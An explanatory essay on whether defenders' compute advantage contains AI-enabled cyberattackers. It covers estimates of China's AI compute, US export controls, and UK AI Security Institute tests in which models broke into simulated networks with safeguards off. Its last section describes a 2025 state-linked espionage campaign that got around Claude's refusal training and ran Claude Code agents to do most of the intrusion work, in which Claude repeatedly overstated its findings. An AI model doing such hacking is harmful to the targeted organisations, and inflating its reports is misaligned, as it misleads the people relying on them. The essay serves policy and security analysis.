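# AI cyberattackers with large compute: great powers, sanctioned states and criminal industries

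## The argument that defenders win because they hold most of the compute

Attackers and defenders now use the same kinds of AI model. A model that can find a flaw in a program for a thief can also find it for the program's owner, who can then fix it, and researchers disagree about which side gains more. One optimistic view, the majority argument, is that defenders will control most of the world's computing power, so they will run more AI than any attacker can and contain whatever a hostile program or person attempts. "Defenders" here means governments, large companies, security firms and everyone else who protects networks. A compute minority is an attacker with much less computing power than the defenders.

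Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in July 2024 and again in August 2026 that defenders win because they hold most of the compute. The argument is clearly strong when the attacker is a lone hacker or a single AI agent that has escaped its owner's control, but it is less clear how well it applies to a state with its own data centers and models, or to a criminal industry that earns billions.

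### Compute, models and agents

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and then to run it, which engineers call inference. Training happens once per model, but running the model uses compute every time, so the amount of compute someone holds limits how many copies of a model they can run at once, and for how long.

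Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated speed of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations (simple, low-precision arithmetic) that a chip can in theory perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, so Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one. Rated speed is a crude guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, because memory and the links between chips matter too. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a proposal for an index of inference capacity that includes both. The companies that use compute also may not own it. Cloud companies, for example, own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

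Time's report on Zuckerberg's 2024 essay explained two ways that companies make AI models available. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models closed and sell access over the internet. The models run on chips the provider controls, and the provider can monitor how customers use them and bar those who misuse them. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, the internal numbers that training produces, so that anyone could download them and run the models on their own machines. An attacker who uses an open-weight model has to own or rent chips but doesn't need anyone's permission.

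More compute helps find software flaws because the work is a search whose results are quick to check, since a break-in either works or fails. An AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts in steps, reads some code, tries something, looks at the result and tries again. Two runs of the same model take different paths, so ten agents try more approaches than one, and an agent with more compute can pursue each approach further.

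The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models in April 2026 on a simulated attack against a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, and no other model finished it. Mythos was still improving as it approached the token limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) puts the price at $12,500 an attempt. At that price, the ten attempts cost $125,000, or a little over $40,000 for each success.

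Defenders can use the same effort to find their own weaknesses. AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models (the most capable at the time) to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of the institute's cloud platform, and they found and fixed several real ones.

Breunig concluded from the April test that if models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, a system's owner has to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. He compared this to the "proof of work" behind some cryptocurrencies, where whoever does the most computing wins. If he is right, the majority argument is almost self-evident, provided that defenders do outspend their attackers.

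### Zuckerberg's version, and the states it set aside

The 2024 essay came out alongside a new generation of Llama models and defended Meta's decision to give them away. Critics feared that criminals would misuse openly released models. Zuckerberg replies that open release gives everyone models of a similar generation, so the remaining difference between users is how much compute they have to run them. Governments and large institutions have far more compute than criminals do. He concludes that they "will be able to check bad actors with less compute", and that open release is safe because it keeps the models alike.

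The argument assumes that large actors will turn their compute to defense, and that they will be the ones defending. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, immediately disputed the second assumption. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent," he told Time, and he expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to entrench their own power.

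Zuckerberg argued that larger actors will check smaller ones, but he did not extend this claim to countries with very large resources, such as China. To stay ahead of them, he wanted the United States to build a strong open ecosystem and its leading companies to work closely with the government and allies, so that the government and allies benefit first from each advance. He also thought that closing the models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies fall far short of the security needed to stop it. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI replied that Zuckerberg's remedy for theft was to hand the models over for free.

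The essay's argument about compute applies to gangs, while its argument about staying ahead applies to great powers. People who cite the essay as a general reason for calm tend to apply the compute argument to great powers too. The essay's concession about espionage makes this harder to justify, because a state that can steal the best models leaves defenders with more compute but no better models.

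Zuckerberg restated the position on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that a single person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost any system, but that if everyone has that ability, every system gets hardened. He wrote that defenders "will also have more compute", which lets them get more intelligence from the same models, and that in some cases they will have better models. In 2024 he treated the greater compute of governments and institutions as a fact to rely on. He now adds that society has to make sure that those who keep bad actors in check always hold the greater balance of power.

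He also said the argument could fail if an AI that improves itself learned to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of computing. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. To deal with rival countries, he supported continued American controls on chip exports and proposed that AI companies give the US government early versions of new models so that it can harden critical systems before the models are released. These proposals make much more sense if the lead over a rival state is narrow and depends on policy than if defenders already have a permanent majority of compute.

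### The argument as an inequality

It helps to write the claim down in a form that shows what has to be true. Defense holds if

u_d × q_d × C_d ≥ r × u_a × q_a × C_a

where the subscript d stands for the defenders and a for the attacker. C is the total compute a side controls, for instance in H100-equivalents. The share of it that the side actually puts to work on cyberattack or cyber defense is u, so that u × C is its mobilized compute. The quality of its models is q. The last symbol, r, is the amount of defensive effort needed to offset one unit of attack.

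Zuckerberg's 2024 argument is that defense holds because the two q's are equal and C_d is much larger than C_a. For that to follow, the shares of compute that the two sides mobilize must also not differ by more than the defenders' lead in total compute, and r must not be large.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the effective ratio depends on u. Suppose the defenders have seven times the attacker's compute and both sides run equally good models. The attacker mobilizes 5% of its compute and the defenders mobilize 0.5% of theirs. If the attacker's total is 1, the attacker uses 0.05 and the defenders use 7 × 0.005, or 0.035. The effective ratio of defenders to attacker is then 0.7 to 1, so the defenders are behind despite having seven times the compute. To match the attacker, they would have to mobilize about 0.71%.

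Defenders could easily devote a smaller share of their compute to security than attackers devote to hacking. Most compute in rich countries is busy with other things, such as answering customers' questions, ranking advertisements and training the next model, while a hacking unit's compute is there for hacking. But an attacking state also needs compute for its economy, and 5% of a great power's compute would be an enormous commitment. Defenders can also raise their share in an emergency, since nothing physical prevents a cloud company from switching chips from one job to another, but they can't do so in response to an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

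The formula treats model quality, q, as interchangeable with quantity, so a model half as good can make up the difference with twice the chips. The programmer antirez argues, against Breunig, that finding bugs does not work this way. Enough tries will always find a cryptocurrency hash, he reasons, but repeated runs of one model over the same code eventually exhaust the paths the model can take, and after that its intelligence is the limit. His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that can be found only by connecting a missing check, an integer overflow (a number that outgrows the space set aside for it) and a branch of the code that should be unreachable. When he tried a cheap open model on it, the model guessed at the separate pieces without seeing how they combined, and he thinks no number of further tries would have changed that.

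AISI's later report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Those two OpenAI models broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Breunig and antirez can both be right, because the benefit of running a model more depends on how good the model is. Once it is good enough for a given target, running it more helps, at least up to the budgets anyone has tested. Below that level, it may not help at all. A defender with many chips could therefore lose to an attacker with few chips but a model one year newer. Zuckerberg's self-improving AI is the extreme case. If both sides mobilized equally, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would turn a 7 to 1 disadvantage in compute into an effective lead of about 14 to 1.

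Nobody knows the value of r. Military planners have a rule of thumb that an invading army needs three times the defender's numbers, which in this notation would make r one third. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though there is no consensus. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side from the literature. For example, defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, while attackers choose the target and the timing and need to succeed only once. Lohn concluded that the field has too many facets for a single answer on whom AI will favor. He also notes that he and his colleagues had earlier found estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differed by six orders of magnitude. Any number for r would be a guess, so it stays a symbol here. Its value still matters a great deal,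 because in the example above the defenders would win if r were one third and lose if it were 1.

### Does the rising cost of running models favor the attacker?

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) makes the most careful case that r could grow. It was published in September 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run once it is written, so a defender can install it everywhere, but every hour of searching with frontier AI costs money. A defender who wants the best protection everywhere therefore has to pay in proportion to its attack surface (all the points at which someone could attack it), while an attacker pays only for the points it chooses.

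As a rough example, suppose a defender has seven times the attacker's mobilized compute and spreads it evenly over 1,000 separate systems. If the attacker has one unit of compute, each system is protected by 0.007 units, and the attacker can use the full unit against any one of them. Withers thinks this would return cybersecurity to the economics of human hackers, whose time is also expensive and who also pick their targets. He adds that the effect matters most for motivated, well-resourced attackers, the group for which the majority argument was already weakest.

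Withers's own study contains much of the case against this. The price of a given level of AI capability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so a search that only a rich attacker can afford today will soon be cheap enough to run everywhere. However, the newest models stay expensive and do better the longer they run, so rich attackers might still have an advantage for a few months with each new generation of models. AI also helps defenders watch huge networks continuously and respond at machine speed, and they can pool what they learn while attackers have to work in secret. Withers expected AI to favor defenders slightly for the time being. He gave more space to the opposite possibility because it would be so destabilizing, and said the evidence for it was not necessarily stronger.

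The 1,000 systems in the example are also not fully separate, because much of the world's software is built from the same open-source components, and a repair to one of them protects everybody who installs it. Breunig argues in favor of shared code that the companies relying on a component can together spend more on securing it than any one of them could spend on a private replacement. Attackers will also spend more on a shared component, since a flaw in it gives them a way into many systems. And pooling does little for faults that belong to a single organization, like the configuration mistakes that the UK institute found in its own cloud.

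How much of r pooling can remove may depend on whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones find, a question Withers raises but leaves open. If they do, a defender with the best model and enough compute to look everywhere can remove every flaw that an attacker with a weaker model would have found. If weaker models sometimes catch what stronger ones miss, as happens among human researchers, an attacker with an inferior model will still find some flaws. Zuckerberg hopes AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would end the race. Withers also wants more research on proving code secure, but he expects stronger tools to keep finding new flaws in ordinary complex software for the foreseeable future.

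### A small share can still be enough

The inequality compares attackers' compute with defenders' compute, not with the amount a damaging attack takes. An attacker can break into one hospital without having more compute than all the world's defenders. Its share of compute can therefore be small while the absolute amount is still enough to do serious harm. The majority argument rules out that harm only if the defenders' compute is actually at work on the system under attack.

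Since the test results of December 2026, an AI able to carry out an entire cyberattack by itself is no longer speculative, although Withers could still call it that in September 2025. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved the network in the UK institute's Zero Energy test in all 12 runs, in as little as five hours. The network had stronger security controls than the one Mythos beat in April, and its designers had planted no deliberate way in. AISI put the model's median cost at $168, which would pay for roughly 80 hours on one H100 at the low-$2 hourly rental rate that Epoch AI gives for 2024. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because a token price includes the provider's margin and a model of this size needs many chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million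 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the attack used a negligible share of the world's compute.

The test favored the attacker in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no defender was watching the network or fighting back. The lack of a defender matters for the majority argument because defenders are supposed to use their compute for active defense. The result shows what an attacker can do with a few hundred dollars when u_d is zero. A real target guarded by AI agents should cost more to break, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much more.

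Many real networks, however, are closer to the test than to that ideal, and the total compute defenders hold does little for an organization that has none of it. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, argued in 2024 that AI-powered attacks threaten countries with young institutions and very little money far more than they threaten anyone near Silicon Valley. A ministry in such a country may have no AI of its own to use against attackers.

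## How much AI compute China has against the United States

Unlike a poor country's ministry, China has large data centers and its own chip makers and AI developers. It trails the United States in compute by a wide but uncertain margin. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from about 5% to about 14%. They differ mostly because some include only the chips that Chinese companies openly own, while others add chips smuggled into the country and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

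### From 5% to 14%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the low figure for China's share. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and their share had been falling. Five American companies owned more than 70%. The Chinese figure includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought, but not smuggled or rented chips.

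The high figure comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, however they got it. He estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, which he took from Epoch AI. The 2.8 million has four parts.

| Source of compute | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
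|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The two estimates agree where they overlap. Legal purchases plus Huawei's chips (about 700,000 H100-equivalents) come to 1.16 million H100-equivalents, just under 6% of the world total. The smaller Chinese chip makers add one percentage point, smuggling adds a little over two, and remote access adds about five. But this agreement is weak evidence because ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for both Nvidia and Huawei.

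If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the rest of the world has 17.2 million, about six times as much. Across ChinaTalk's range for China, the rest of the world would have between about 3 and 10 times as much. That range is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four component estimates' low ends and high ends, so the true total could only reach them if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be about 2.2 to 4 million, but they may not be fully independent, since a mistake in converting chips to H100-equivalents could affect several of the estimates at once.

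In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, published the day after, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also got about 2.8 million. He considers his method the less precise of the two, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. It is reassuring that two rough methods agree, but some of the agreement must be luck.

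### Chips that China bought or made

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's AI compute, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and for some years Nvidia responded to each new rule by selling a weaker chip that complied. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the first rule, about 237,500 A800s and H800s in the year after it, and about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted those too in April 2025.

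The choice of unit greatly affects how much the H20 adds to China's total. The chip has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But it has very fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, which is what an attacker needs compute for. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million, and the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall to about 4 to 1. That probably overstates the H20's value, since AI agents read a lot of text as they work, and reading depends more on arithmetic speed than writing does.

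China's own chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of them, with roughly 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Alibaba is next, with 470,000 much weaker chips, equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. Nobody outside China has tested Huawei's chips and software well enough to know how much of their rated speed users get.

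### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips usually reach China through middlemen. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asian countries.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 combines a Center for a New American Security study, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with Zakaria's simulation for 2025. The simulation picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, adds up the result, and repeats this 200,000 times. Its median was initially 240,000 H100-equivalents. Then American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of sending billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers toward China. Zakaria raised his lower bound in response, which raised the median to 312,000. Zakaria doesn't present the estimate as reliable,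 and it shouldn't inspire much confidence, since one news story moved it by 30%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) produced a higher figure, 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Epoch AI scaled this down for allegations that may be false or overstated and up for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. This estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI allowed to be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method starts from the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal, so reporters can find the sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a rough number of sellers by a rough volume for each, added an allowance for chips that bypass this market, and got about 700,000.

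Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips, 23% more than ChinaTalk's 378,000. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate is 47% higher, because it thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate in ChinaTalk's sum raises China's total only from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the world's compute.

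Trade statistics support the view that large quantities of chips are smuggled into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought the same mix of chips as the Supermicro servers, about 180,000 H100-equivalents reached China through Malaysia.

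*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure, saying that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The servers in the Supermicro case come to about 141,000 H100-equivalents and would need a little over 100 megawatts, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure runs to a date almost a year later. *No Red Flags* also cites Chinese customs data, which show 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of that mismatch is innocent, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it went first, and the category includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. Prices are better evidence, since servers reaching China from Malaysia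 and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost.

### Rented chips

Remote access means renting chips in another country's data center over the internet. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), this was generally legal for Chinese companies until November 2026, as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China.

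Rented chips can be hard to tell from smuggled ones, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 chips were missing. Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The missing chips, at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, are the second largest item in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling, although its model allows that none of them may have gone to China. If they were in Malaysia all along, they should be counted as remote access, and adding separate estimates of smuggling and renting could count them twice.

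Remote access is the largest and least certain of the four parts of ChinaTalk's estimate. Zakaria added up the known projects, then multiplied the total by a factor to account for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. All four big American cloud companies declined to tell him what share of their compute serves Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, instead gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the true number probably near the bottom.

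For an attacker, compute rented abroad is less dependable than compute at home, because it is subject to foreign law and its owner can monitor customers and cut them off. How much this constrains a Chinese hacking unit depends on the owner. A company that borrows money from its Chinese customer, as Megaspeed reportedly did from Alibaba, has little reason to monitor that customer closely. Distance is not an obstacle, since a delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference to an attack that takes hours.

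### A larger total by the end of 2026

These figures describe roughly the end of 2025, and China's compute has grown a lot since. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies would have access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. IFP expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027, about 65% of that from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP's count includes the same four parts as ChinaTalk's. It attributes about 24% of China's compute to remote access and about 22% to smuggled chips, according to 정's *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (2026).

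By IFP's estimate, smuggled chips alone came to about a million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for a year earlier and about half of what the SemiAnalysis figure implies. Remote access stayed at about a million, close to ChinaTalk's number. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute, and an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that remote access alone makes up roughly 30% of it.

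Dividing 4.6 million by 20 million gives 23%, which overstates China's share, because the 20 million is a figure for the end of 2025 and the rest of the world also bought many chips in 2026. IFP also puts the United States' lead in training compute at about 16 to 1, much wider than the ratio for all compute. That wider lead matters for who builds the best models, but an attacker who already has a finished model doesn't need training compute.

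China's own statistics allow a rough check of IFP's estimate. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives the industry ministry's count of AI compute in the country at the end of June 2026: 2,185 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second), up 177% in a year. That is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the ministry means 8-bit operations, or about 2.2 million if it means 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. Another half-year at the same pace of growth would bring the 16-bit figure to about 3.7 million, close to IFP's total of 3.6 million without remote access. The match is encouraging, but it depends on a guess about the ministry's unit, and nobody knows how many smuggled chips the ministry counts.

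The gap is much smaller when measured in electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. These figures cover all data centers, including those that store photos and run websites. China has plenty of power and buildings but lacks good chips to put in them. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in the country, with up to 286 megawatts for AI computing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated from satellite images that it has only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Chip counts are therefore a better guide to AI compute, and the 2.3 to 1 ratio understates the US lead.

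### The US rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, and it took effect three days later. 정 reports that a data center outside the United States now needs an American license to rent a Chinese company more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Existing providers have until February 2027 to get a license or stop. The rule covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies but exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media under certain conditions. It also requires licenses for chip exports to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of smuggling is high.

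The effects came quickly. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent expects a future AI model to take longer and that Alibaba may scale back its data center plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that would have served ByteDance in Malaysia. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

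Completely cutting off China's access to rented chips would lower its compute and raise everyone else's by the same amount, because others could use those chips instead. On ChinaTalk's numbers for the end of 2025, China would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents and everyone else would rise from 17.2 to 18.2 million, increasing their advantage over China from about 6 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

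A complete cutoff is unlikely. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad. Enforcement is also limited. The Commerce Department had eight export control officers stationed abroad in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

Direct purchases could still raise China's total. Since December 2025, the United States has allowed licensed sales of the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and better memory. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China. Nvidia has stopped shipping them, and Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, has withheld approval for about 600,000 more that were waiting in Hong Kong. Those 600,000 would exceed all the legal purchases since 2020 that ChinaTalk counted. Part of China's shortage therefore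 results from a policy that Beijing could reverse.

### The gap in 2027 and 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, estimates how different American policies would change the compute gap. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, which is a slightly different ratio from that of China to the rest of the world.

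In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud companies. The United States then has 7 times China's compute in 2027. In the other, the United States enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, which doubles its lead in 2027 from 6 times China's compute to 12 times. Rhodium considers an inconsistent policy between the two most likely, since fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences in the White House keep the United States from committing to either.

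By 2030, the gap between American and Chinese compute depends on how many chips China can make. With deals, the most lenient American policy, the gap shrinks to 5 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly and 3 to 1 if it grows fast. With strict enforcement, the strictest policy, it is 17 to 1 with slow growth and 5 to 1 with fast growth. China would therefore be about as far behind with fast growth under the strictest policy as with slow growth under the most lenient one.

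Most of the evidence suggests that China's production of AI chips will grow slowly. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relies on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's entire usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. An earlier estimate by IFP put Chinese production of AI chips in 2026 at 1% to 2% of American production. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and some buyers wait more than a year for its latest chips.

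Some evidence suggests that the gap will narrow. Huawei says its next training chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and Epoch AI expects China's disadvantage in usable memory to shrink from 73:1 in 2026 to 11:1 in 2028. But Epoch also expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3:1 to 9:1 over the same two years, which would cancel much of the gain. Beijing aims to quadruple the country's AI compute by 2030, a far slower pace than in the past year. The wide end of Rhodium's range looks more likely than the narrow end, provided that the United States enforces its rules.

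The difference between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1 matters a great deal for training the best models, but it matters less for the majority argument than it seems to. Suppose China put 1% of its compute into cyberattacks, both sides ran equally good models, and one unit of defense offset one unit of attack. The United States would have to put 0.33% of its compute into defense at 3 to 1, and 0.06% at 17 to 1. American defenders could commit either of these small shares, but they would still lose if they didn't or if their compute was in the wrong places.

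### What 1% of China's compute could do

The ratio also doesn't show how much an attack costs in absolute terms. For example, one percent of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 28,000, which would cost about $1.3 million a day to rent at $2 an hour each. The $2 is an assumption close to 2024 rental prices, which may well have changed since.

The most useful price for an attack is $168, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. At that price, $1.3 million a day pays for about 8,000 attack runs. The model's fastest run cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

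If chips rent for more than $2, the daily value goes up, but the number of attack runs China can do with them stays the same. That number depends on how many chip-hours a run takes, which nobody outside OpenAI knows, so the figure of 8,000 runs could easily be several times too low or too high.

The test was also easier than a real attack because the safeguards were off, the model had a head start and nobody was defending the network. Against a company with a good security team, many of the 8,000 runs would fail, and their noise would probably expose the attacker.

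A more basic problem is that GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed American model. China can't run it on its own chips unless it steals the weights, and the public version has safeguards. Without the weights, China would have to use a Chinese model, and 8,000 runs of a model that isn't good enough might achieve nothing, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same network suggest. IFP estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If that gap holds, China should have a model as capable as Astra some time in 2027.

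Compute is still not the limiting factor. If a sufficiently capable Chinese model needed 100 times as much compute for each run, 1% of China's compute would be enough for 80 runs a day, or about 29,000 a year. Under the November rule, a Chinese company can rent about 750 H100s abroad without a license, which would be enough for more than 200 runs a day at the original amount of compute per run. The rule can slow the training of new Chinese models, but it barely restricts the small amounts of compute that attackers need.

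China therefore has a minority of the compute by every estimate here, and it would still have a minority in all of Rhodium's scenarios for 2030. But it has far more than an attack campaign needs. By ChinaTalk's count, the 28,000 H100-equivalents in the example are about 3% of what Chinese companies had already built for themselves, so China could mount the campaign without smuggled or rented chips.

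## The 2025 espionage campaign run on Anthropic's Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a hacking group was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. The group ran its campaign on an American model even though China had more than enough compute of its own for one. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November.

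### Hours for the model, minutes for its operators

The operators picked about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got around the training Anthropic gives Claude to refuse such work. They wrote a framework that ran many copies of Claude Code at once, gave each copy a job such as scanning a network or testing a password, and started the next stage when the results came in. The framework could work on several targets in parallel and resume a campaign over several days.

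Against a typical target, Claude mapped the network, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. It then reported its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision about which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

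These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the human review took five to twenty minutes. If the longer jobs also had the longer reviews, the person worked about 3% to 6% as long as Claude did, so one operator could have supervised about 20 such jobs at once. The real number was probably lower, because Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10% to 20%.

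Some of that effort must have gone into checking Claude's claims. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also make the 80% to 90% figure less impressive, since it presumably includes work that led nowhere.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group succeeded against about one target in seven. It is hard to judge that rate because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets. But a spy agency can gain a lot from a single success, and there is evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer operations.

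### Why use an American model?

A shortage of compute is a poor explanation. Each attempt by Claude Mythos Preview on the UK institute's test network cost $12,500. At that rate, one attempt on each of 30 targets would cost $375,000, about the price of renting 1% of China's compute for seven hours. The comparison is loose, because the campaign used an earlier model and may have needed many attempts per target. But even if it needed ten times as much compute, 1% of China's total could have supplied it in three days.

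Model quality is a better explanation. American models were ahead of Chinese ones, and a lead of even a few months matters a lot when a task is barely possible. This task seems to have been barely possible for Claude, given how often it made things up. A slightly weaker model might have produced so many false leads that checking them took longer than doing the work by hand.

But hackers don't always use the best model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and all of its hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos. This is only weak evidence against the quality explanation, because Fable and Mythos have stronger safeguards against hacking.

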